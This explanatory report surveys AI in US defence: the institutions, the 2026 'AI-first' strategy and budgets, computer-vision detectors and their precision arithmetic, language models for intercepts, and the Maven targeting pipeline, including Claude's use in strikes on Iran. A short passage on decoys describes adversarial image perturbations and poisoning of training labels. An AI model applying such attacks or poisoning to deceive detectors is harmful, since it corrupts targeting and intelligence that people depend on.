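# Artificial intelligence in the US defence establishment: military uses, competition with rivals and the government's part in advanced AI

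## The institutions, the kinds of AI they use, and how the military came to adopt them

Artificial intelligence in US defence means software that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that once needed trained people, such as reading images, translating intercepts, proposing targets, steering drones and defending networks. The military has paid for AI research since the 1960s, but wide use began only in 2017, with programs that pick out vehicles and buildings in drone video. Since about 2023, use has shifted towards large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, code and operate software. Private companies build the strongest of these models, mostly for civilian customers. The government therefore buys access to a technology whose development it does not direct, while its officials describe AI as a race, above all with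 China.

### The institutions

The Department of Defense (DoD), or Pentagon, is the US defence ministry, with about three million military and civilian personnel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), an executive order of September 2025 gave it the secondary name "Department of War". Its recent documents therefore use that name.

Within the DoD, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force recruit, train and equip troops. They pay for much of the AI built into machines, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. They also run their own networks. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network-defence team of AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), but the team is not yet operating.

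Wars are directed by combatant commands rather than by the services. Each command is a headquarters that directs US forces in one region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or for one function, as Cyber Command does for operations on networks. Their staffs are the main users of software for targeting and campaign planning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to add a command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command's planners aim for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that without it Hegseth could delegate the authorities already available.

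The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI adoption across the DoD. Two of the programmes listed on its website come up often in this field. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines sensor data, AI detections and strike planning on one map. The War Data Platform gives other software a common layer for accessing the department's data. Since January 2026 the CDAO has been one of several bodies under a single chief technology officer, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The others include the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial products into the forces, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside researchers for long-range work. In June 2026, for example, DARPA invited proposals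 on decentralised AI under the title *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*.

Three of the four most important intelligence agencies here belong to the DoD. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and it uses AI to transcribe, translate and sort far more speech and text than its staff could get through. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses pictures from satellites and aircraft, and runs much of the DoD's computer vision. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces and uses machine learning to keep its databases on their units and equipment up to date. The fourth, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), is independent of the DoD. It recruits human sources and writes assessments for the president, and it has built language-model tools that help its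 analysts search and summarise.

### Four kinds of AI

When an official speaks of "AI", the word may cover several technologies that work differently and go wrong differently.

Computer vision finds and labels objects in images or video. Developers show a model many thousands of images in which people have marked objects such as trucks, and adjust the model until its marks match the human ones. Given a new image, the model returns a box around each suspected truck and a score for how strong the match is. Accuracy drops when new images differ from the training images, for example because of snow, an unusual camera angle or netting over a truck.

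Some models make predictions from tables of records instead of pictures. A model trained on old maintenance logs learns which readings tended to precede an engine failure, then estimates how likely each engine in service is to fail in the next month. These estimates are reliable only if the logs are accurate and the aircraft are flown much as they were when the logs were kept.

Software that controls a vehicle takes readings from cameras, radar and satellite navigation, estimates where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, chooses a path and sends commands to the motors, repeating these steps many times a second. The degree of human control varies enormously. Some drones only hold their height while a pilot steers by radio, and others fly a whole route alone or coordinate with nearby drones. Humans have the least control over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and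 engage targets without further human action. Many military drones contain very little AI, so the budget figures for "autonomous and remotely operated" systems are a poor measure of AI spending.

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word should come next. The text is often right and usually fluent, even when it is wrong. An AI agent is such a model set up to carry out a task over many steps by using software tools. The model picks a step, such as a database search, then other software runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next step. An agent can complete hours of staff work with limited human direction, but an early mistake may affect everything that follows. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one military version and on persistent concerns about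 the power and governance of such agents.

### From the Third Offset to commercial models

The military's interest in AI grew out of an old worry about being outnumbered. In the 1950s US planners relied on nuclear weapons to offset a larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s they relied on guided weapons, stealth and better sensors. By 2014 China and Russia also had many guided weapons. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel called for a third "offset", a new technical lead that would again make up for rivals' numbers. His deputy, Robert Work, argued that it should come from AI and autonomy, used mainly to help people decide faster and to pair them with machines.

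Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017. Drones over Iraq and Syria were filming far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven first used computer vision to mark the people, vehicles and buildings in it. The team had its first algorithms in the field by the end of the year, which is very fast for the Pentagon, partly by using commercial companies, including Google.

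Google's employees learned of the contract in early 2018, and more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to pull out. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. But the DoD had lost one of the world's leading AI companies over how its technology might be used, and the same question arose again with language models.

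In 2018 the DoD also founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread this kind of work beyond Maven. In 2022 it merged the centre with its data office and its digital service to form the CDAO, because most AI projects depend on usable data. ChatGPT came out that November, and in 2023 the CDAO opened a task force on generative AI. In the summer of 2025 the DoD signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google had dropped its weapons pledge earlier that year. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, an internal site for commercial models, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

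### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), that ordered the DoD to become an "AI-first" force. Staffs were to rebuild each procedure as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to existing routines. Hegseth judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and he told buyers to get new models within 30 days of release, on terms that permit any lawful use.

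Some of the orders gave officials new powers over their colleagues. The CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses a request must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an AI Integration Lead. Organisers of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a review of their funding.

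Most of the strategy's practical content lies in seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports:

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together in contests to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decisions, from planning a campaign to striking a target.
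- Ender's Foundry speeds up AI-based simulation and the feedback between simulations and operations.
- Open Arsenal shortens the path from technical intelligence to a new weapon, with a stated goal of "hours not years".
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence, replacing "static postures" with "dynamic pressure", a description that leaves the actual software obscure.
- GenAI.mil gives the whole workforce access to commercial language models.
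- Enterprise Agents works out how to build and deploy agents quickly and securely for office work.

Hegseth ordered that the military users meant to take over each project give a first demonstration of it within six months, which meant by 9 July 2026. The evidence that the projects met this deadline is patchy.

Swarm Forge has the best case. In its call for demonstrations, the CDAO wrote that the United States lacks both the stock and the doctrine to use cheap, coordinated robots in large numbers. The Potomac Officers Club, a trade group, described a test in January at Camp Blanding, Florida, where troops sent four drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. Officials billed it as the first "kinetic drone swarm" on US soil, though the swarm was small and the targets could not fire back. The CDAO then chose 25 companies for a larger event, Crucible 2, which the trade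 site ExecutiveGov listed for 22 to 26 June. The listing was published before the event, so it does not show whether the event took place or how the drones performed.

Agent Network has launched, but no trial of it has been confirmed. ExecutiveGov dated the launch to "just weeks after" the Crucible 2 selection and described a system whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. GenAI.mil was in service before Hegseth signed the memorandum. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that users demonstrated Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant or Enterprise Agents on time.

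### Budgets for AI and autonomy

The official figures overlap, and several are easy to confuse. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) has a line for autonomous and remotely operated systems, but its list of innovation spending has no separate total for AI. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the main sources are three Department of War documents: the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), its companion *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and a set of briefing slides titled *Budget Overview* (2026). All the sums below are requests to Congress.

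| Amount | Fiscal year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 billion | 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems in the air, on land and at sea |
| $54.0 billion | 2027 | The same category, including $39.2 billion of one-time money |
| $53.6 billion | 2027 | "Drone Dominance", all one-time money: the same $39.2 billion, plus $14.4 billion for defence against drones |
| Over $74 billion | 2027 | Drone Dominance plus other drone and counter-drone programmes |
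| $58.5 billion | 2027 | AI together with command-and-control networks, including $46.0 billion of one-time money |

The $58.5 billion is the nearest thing to an AI budget. The DoD describes it in one chapter as investment in AI alone, but elsewhere in the same book includes Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to link sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services. Of this, $46.0 billion would buy computing capacity: government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, regional centres near the combatant commands, and containers of chips that troops can take into the field. Another $6.8 billion would put existing AI into equipment and office systems, $2.3 billion would go to the Maven Smart System and a related network for coordinating strikes, and $2.2 billion would pay for research. The seven projects would receive an extra $500 million in one-time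 funding. A further $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified.

Most of the drone money would go to one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the 2027 request for the group at $54.6 billion, compared with $225.9 million the year before. The group replaced Replicator, an earlier programme to field large numbers of cheap drones. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that most of the group's funding would also come from the one-time bill.

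Nearly all the new money in these requests depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority under a special procedure. The DoD asked for $1.1 trillion through the regular yearly process and another $350 billion through reconciliation. Without this one-time money, the request for autonomous systems falls from $54.0 billion to $14.8 billion, not far above the 2026 request, and the request for AI and command networks falls from $58.5 billion to at most $12.5 billion.

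The bill's prospects are poor. Senate appropriators already doubted it in June, Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). In November Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senators have tried to rescue part of it by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own spending bill. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that steady yearly increases work better than "one-time infusions of cash alone". The Senate bill has $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. If most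 of that comes out of the $69 billion, as the wording suggests, roughly $20 billion would be left for everything else, less than half of what the DoD wants for AI computing.

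## Intelligence analysis: images, intercepts and written reports

Project Maven began because drones filmed more video than analysts could watch, and the gap has widened since. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maxar sells imagery and had no reason to understate the amount, and much of what its satellites photograph each day is cloud, sea and empty desert. Still, 85 years is about 31,000 days, so at that rate it would take about 31,000 analysts to keep up with Maxar alone. NGA, the agency that analyses such pictures for the DoD, has a little over 15,000 people in total, according to its deputy director, Markham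 (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*. NGA's director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal 2032.

Hiring more people to watch video would not solve the problem, even if there were money to do it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case from Maven's early days in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

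### How a detector finds an object

Commands and agencies first request pictures of particular places, and satellites or drones take them with ordinary cameras, infrared sensors or radar, which works through cloud and at night. A satellite picture is too large for an object-detection model to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles.

A detector must be trained on labelled images before it can find objects in those tiles. Labellers draw a box around each object in a training picture and choose its name from a fixed list. The model learns only the categories on that list, so one trained on the label "vehicle" cannot tell a launcher from a lorry. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, labellers had marked 150,000 images by December 2017, and the training set later grew to at least 4 million. In November 2025 NGA gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling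 contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. Some of the best labellers are NGA's own experienced staff. In a June 2025 speech, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, called for people with decades of experience to act as "coaches and mentors" to the models.

Developers then train the model by slightly adjusting its millions of internal numbers, many thousands of times, until its boxes match the ones people drew. They test it on labelled pictures kept out of training. A good result predicts good performance only on pictures like those in the test, so NGA has begun to accredit models against common standards and to require a "model card" describing each one. By May 2025 it had accredited two models (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

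After the trained model scores the boxes in a new picture, software discards those below a chosen threshold and passes on the rest as detections. Whitworth said NGA gets millions of these a day. An analyst opens a flagged tile, compares it with older pictures of the same place and with other sources, then confirms, corrects or rejects the label. Analysts do much of this checking in the Maven Smart System, which puts a yellow box around each potential target on the screen.

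Developers retrain the model on the analyst's corrections, a process that used to take months. NGA has since tested a field kit called GAMBLER with several Army and Marine units, and Whitworth said it trains a model for a unit's particular needs in hours or days. Analysts mostly see tiles that the detector has flagged, so they rarely correct its misses. The retrained model will tend to miss the same things unless somebody also checks a random sample of the unflagged tiles.

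### Why most alarms can be false

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The false-positive rate is the share of empty image tiles on which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and analysts notice it most because they spend their day checking alarms.

If a satellite picture is divided into 100,000 tiles and 100 of them contain a missile launcher, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will find 90 launchers and miss 10. It will also flag 1% of the 99,900 empty tiles, producing 999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 90 ÷ (90 + 999), or about 8%.

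This happens because launchers are rare. If half of the tiles contained one, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%, so testing on a set with many launchers gives a flattering result. Accuracy is an even more misleading measure, because the detector in this example is right on 99.0% of tiles, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%.

A precision of 8% can still be very useful. At 30 seconds a tile, one person would need more than 830 hours to check all 100,000 tiles, but only about nine to check the 1,089 alarms. Those nine hours are hard, because the analyst must reject almost every alarm without starting to do so out of habit. The 10 missed launchers are among the nearly 99,000 tiles that nobody will check. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Which error is worse depends on the task. A team watching for a surprise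 attack will tolerate many false alarms, while a team choosing what to bomb should not accept any false alarm that it could have caught.

A second sensor changes the calculation. Suppose a radar detector with the same recall and false-positive rate scans the same tiles. The analyst could ask for alarms only where both detectors flag a tile, or where either one does.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers found, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
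|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Camera and radar agree, with unrelated errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Camera and radar agree, but radar also errs on 30% of the camera's false alarms | 81 | 300 | 21% |
| Either one fires, with unrelated errors | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Agreement between sensors is strong evidence only to the extent that their mistakes are unrelated. A shadow that resembles a launcher in a camera image will not show up on radar, but a long lorry with a crane on its back may resemble a launcher in both.

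### How accurate Maven's detectors have been

Published accuracy figures are few and old. Maven's first detector went to the Middle East in December 2017 to process video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That single figure does not distinguish missed objects from false alarms.

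Maven faced a harder test after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Soldiers from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps went to Europe to help set up a targeting cell, but the detectors they brought were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Katrina Manson told Bateman. The team gathered more satellite pictures, called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, and had models retrained overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The detectors then began to find things. This is good evidence that retraining works when new pictures are plentiful, although a long column of tanks on a road is an especially easy subject to train on.

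The best comparison with people comes from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg report on the same corps. The corps's analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. In snow, which forces would face in a war in northern Europe, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These figures come from one unit and do not show how often the analysts or Maven raised false alarms.

Those results are now almost three years old. Computer vision has improved since then and NGA has labelled many more pictures, so the current detectors are probably a good deal better. It's hard to say how much better, because officials now mostly publish figures about speed:

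- Whitworth said in May 2025 that the delay before Maven's models return a result had improved by 80% in a year.
- Combatant commands told NGA that Maven had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases", Markham testified in March 2026. The deputy director added that automated tools in NGA's regional data hubs do about 30% of basic analytic work.
- Analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.

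A faster detector lets analysts get through more pictures, but they can still miss the same share of launchers if it is no more accurate. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human detection among Maven's objectives but gives no figure. As of early December 2026, no recall or precision figures for Maven's current detectors are public. Secrecy is reasonable here, since publishing the recall rate for a type of launcher would help its owner work out how to hide it. But without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the gap of 2024 has closed.

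More recent evidence is discouraging. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms, which they had built to find things like tanks in satellite images, to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025, the algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone were part of the reason, so the poor results don't reflect only the quality of the detectors.

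### Decoys and deliberate deception

An opponent can also cause such mistakes deliberately, and the cheapest way is to build a dummy. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at them after its drones had spotted them. Russian operators were viewing the drone images, so dummies can deceive people as well as AI. AI increases the scale of the problem, because a dummy design that works against a detector will work on every picture the detector processes.

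In the earlier example, 89% of alarms were right when both sensors agreed. If the enemy puts out 100 dummies that look like launchers to both camera and radar, they add 81 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are right drops to 47%. A second sensor helps only if it measures something the dummies lack, such as engine heat or radio traffic. Watching over time also helps, because real launchers need fuel, crews and guards, and leave tracks.

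A US Army test in 2020 shows how little a detection proves about a target. Soldiers at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, used an AI program that picked out a tank in satellite images. They confirmed the choice, and a rocket launcher destroyed the target. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* calls it a decommissioned tank, while other accounts call it an inflatable one. The difference didn't matter in a test, but in a war an army would have wasted a guided rocket on either.

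Netting, paint and unusual parking can hide an object by pushing its score below the threshold, much as snow does. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture can also make a model mislabel it, even if a person can't see them. These attacks are easiest for somebody who has a copy of the model and can edit the picture directly. An army photographed by satellite usually has neither the model nor access to the picture, so any pattern it paints must work from many angles and in changing light. Corrupted training data may be the more serious worry, because NGA relies on contractors to label millions of pictures, and a few thousand wrong labels would be hard to notice.

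### Language models for intercepts and documents

The NSA has the same shortage of people to analyze sound and text. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Imbordino expected that analysts would soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information "much more quickly" than current methods, which can take days or weeks. He was describing what the agency wants and gave no measured result.

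When a phone call is intercepted, a speech-recognition model first turns the sound into text in the original language. A language model then translates the text, and may also tag the people, places and organisations in it. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the first model gets the name of a village wrong, the translation will contain the wrong village in fluent English, and an analyst who searches for the right one won't find the call. Dialect, bad lines and private slang all make this more likely, and people who expect to be overheard have good reason to talk in ways the training data may not cover. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* quotes a general warning from an NSA researcher that on data unlike its training data, an algorithm "will behave in unpredictable ways".

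Search has changed more than translation. Older systems looked for exact words, while newer ones turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the analyst's question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest, so a question about "fuel shortages" can bring up a message about trucks that could not leave the depot. To produce a summary, the system gives the best passages to a language model and instructs it to answer from them and cite each one.

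Citations let the analyst check that a statement is in the sources, but they don't reveal relevant passages that the search missed. Such a miss is a failure of recall, like the ten missed launchers. The arithmetic for rare objects also applies to messages. If one message in a thousand matters, even a good filter will return mostly irrelevant ones, and a summary of what it returns can look like a finding.

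According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that using the models "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" their output. He was talking about legal compliance as well as correctness, since the law restricts what the NSA may do with Americans' communications. The rule is sensible for material that reaches an analyst, but it can't apply to messages the software has already filtered out, because the purpose of filtering is that nobody has to read them.

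NGA has published better evidence on text than the NSA, from its work warning ships about hazards. One tool reads port websites, notices to mariners and commercial images to keep track of harbour installations, and has shortened data preparation by 90%. Another sorts 1,100 messages a day for the Maritime Safety Office. Whitworth said that it cut processing time by about 65% and data-entry errors by 35%. Few figures in this field measure errors. However, this task has standard formats and no enemy trying to deceive analysts, so the error figure is weak evidence of how well such tools would handle intercepted calls.

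Language models are also coming into use in image analysis. An NGA official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the agency hoped for models combining images and text that would let analysts "query images and get text results back". A simpler method is to turn each detection into a line of text giving the object, place and time. A language model can then search thousands of these lines for patterns across weeks. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven at NGA, described this ability to Manson, according to CSIS. Bill Vass of Booz Allen, a contractor that helped to develop Maven, told Politico in 2025 that the old system could find a platoon of tanks, for example, while the new one should judge whether the platoon is moving to attack from the side.

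AI that could explain what an adversary intends to do with its tanks would be a real advance, since intelligence is mostly about intent. Written summaries also make errors in identifying objects harder to spot. Someone who opens the original image can see that a supposed launcher is a crane, but a commander who only reads that launchers are gathering near a border would miss the mistake unless the summary links to the images and somebody follows the links.

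### Intelligence that no person has touched

The Wikipedia article on Project Maven, citing Politico, wrongly gives June 2026 as the date by which NGA would begin using Maven to send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. The Politico article, reprinted by the Turkish site Kritik Bakis as *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), contains no such deadline. It was published in September 2025 and reported an announcement Whitworth made "In June", which must mean June 2025.

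By then the practice had already begun. On 3 June 2025 Whitworth told a conference that NGA had adopted a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), for products that no human had worked on. According to Freedberg (2025), who reported the speech for Breaking Defense, the label shows whether a machine examined the image, sent out the result, or did both. Software writes the label from the contents of each product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have this information so that they could judge the risk and ask questions.

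So no switch was due in June 2026, and there is no sign that one took place. It is less clear how much these products contain. An automatic notice that six ships are in a harbour, with coordinates and a picture, would qualify for the label, and so would a page of argument about where the ships are going. Hvylya's *From Seabed to Space*, a Ukrainian article of March 2026, assumes the more ambitious kind and describes AI as "writing the analysis that shaped American policy". Whitworth's public remarks don't support so strong a claim. He said in the same speech that a person may need to double-check the model for targeting, warning of attack and safe navigation, the three jobs that NGA itself puts at the centre of its work.

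Bredenkamp, who succeeded Whitworth in November 2025, has taken a similar position. In May 2026 Bredenkamp announced a plan to make NGA "an AI first organization" and said that people would remain "in the loop on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reported that AI and data management are becoming core expectations for NGA's new and existing staff. In a notice to industry about what it wants to buy in fiscal 2027, NGA described intelligence that is "autonomous, predictive" but still involves "human-machine teaming".

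NGA has not said how many machine-generated products it sends out or how often they are wrong. The label is a good idea, and better than anything the other agencies are known to have. But a commander learns from it only that a machine did the work, and would also need the machine's precision to know whether one in twelve of its alarms is correct or eight in nine.

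## Targeting software: from a detected object to a strike

A commander who learns that a missile launcher is parked near a border still has to decide whether and when to attack it, and with what weapon. US forces now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software often just called Maven. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the 24 hours from the morning of 28 February 2026. A missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school that morning.

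### One target from start to finish

Suppose the launcher is parked beside a road. Before anyone can attack it, the software has to combine what the sensors have recorded about the place. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many sensors use their own data formats, so analysts used to move between terminals, sometimes with paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

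A computer-vision model marks the launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, the staff must still establish that the launcher is a lawful target, decide how urgent it is compared with other targets, and find out who lives nearby. Fixed sites such as bases and depots usually don't need to be detected, because planners take them from a database of known facilities, often long before a war.

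For each confirmed target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, missiles or guns that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A jet might be ten minutes away but short of fuel, while a rocket battery could fire in four minutes but with a less suitable warhead. The software then passes the strike request up the chain of command, and the approved order goes to the unit that will fire. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in March 2026 that the process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection between them by hand.

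After the strike, staff use drones and satellites to see what happened. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) describes three stages of this "battle damage assessment". The first two answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

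Software could take over some of these steps much more safely than others:

| Step | What the software does now | What people do now | Could it run without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Merges the feeds on one map | Direct drones and satellites | It mostly does already |
| Detection | Marks and labels objects | Set the threshold for an alarm | It does already |
| Confirmation | Shows the image and related reports | Accept or reject the label | Yes, but every false alarm would pass through |
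| Choice of weapon | Ranks the options | Pick one | Yes, since most of it is arithmetic |
| Approval | Sends the request to the right officer | Decide whether to strike | Technically easy, and the riskiest step to hand over |
| Damage assessment | Gathers new images and stores results | Judge what happened and why | The first stage partly, the third hardly |

Computers are well suited to choosing a weapon, because distance, fuel and flying time are known and mistakes are easy to spot. Determining whether a building is still a barracks is much harder, and nobody can do it from the other data on the screen if those data are old.

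### What language models add

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, another provides assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build and test new language-model functions without writing code. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, received several possible courses of action, and advanced one of them from the same window. The scenario was invented, and Palantir was still planning the features shown. In posts from March 2026, the company describes something similar, in which AI agents take detections from drones and return recommendations.

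An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official did not explain how this was measured.

Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on the DoD's classified networks. The department then ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over permitted uses. Claude was only one part of Maven, as Defense One pointed out in March, correcting some early coverage of the Iran war that had treated it as the whole targeting system. Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). US forces also used Claude, through an unnamed Palantir system, in the operation that captured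 the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026.

"Target identification" could mean anything from summarising ten reports about a known air base to proposing a building nobody had considered. The technology site The Decoder, in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, wrote that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". CSIS makes the weaker claim that Maven as a whole helped to strike that many. No public record shows which sites, if any, Claude proposed.

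### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with its suppliers. Soldiers practised the whole targeting process, first in simple simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. The developers produced a new version every 90 days for the soldiers to try. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell, widely considered the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

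The software probably saves a lot of labour, because so much of the old work was copying data between systems, but the ratio of 100 to 1 shouldn't be taken literally. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Most of the people interviewed had helped to build or buy Maven. No one ran a controlled trial in which similar teams worked on the same targets with and without the software. Probasco doesn't define the "performance" that the corps matched, and the ratio doesn't measure mistakes. The 2,000 may also include support staff whose equivalents were left out of the count of 20, and the 2003 cell was fighting a real enemy.

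Army leaders hope to go further. Their vision is for units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared this work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour and have 72 seconds for each. If a second person had to check every decision, it would be 36 seconds. (Probasco does not say that a cell of 20 would make all 1,000, so these numbers only illustrate the pace.)

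That may be enough for a launcher in a field with its crew beside it. For a building, someone should compare old and new satellite pictures, look at public maps and read what colleagues have written about the site, which is hard to do properly in a minute. This checking is better done in advance, and for fixed sites there is usually time.

### Linking every sensor to every weapon

Maven is also the most advanced piece of a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" to the separate services, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and networks. The DoD has pursued the idea since 2019. If CJADC2 worked fully, a Navy radar could find a target and an Army battery could fire at it within moments, without anyone retyping the coordinates. Many programmes contribute to CJADC2, which is a capability rather than a single product.

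The Scarlet Dragon exercises demonstrated parts of this process. In October 2021 several services and combatant commands connected their own tools to Maven, and the Space Force joined in February 2023. Maven can also limit what each user sees according to their role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in an exercise that year.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget. That makes it harder to cancel and easier to fund for many years. Feinberg moved its oversight to the CDAO within 30 days and asked Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, to study a permanent home for it in a possible CJADC2 office. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS extrapolated a figure of roughly 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim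 that the number of users doubles every six months.

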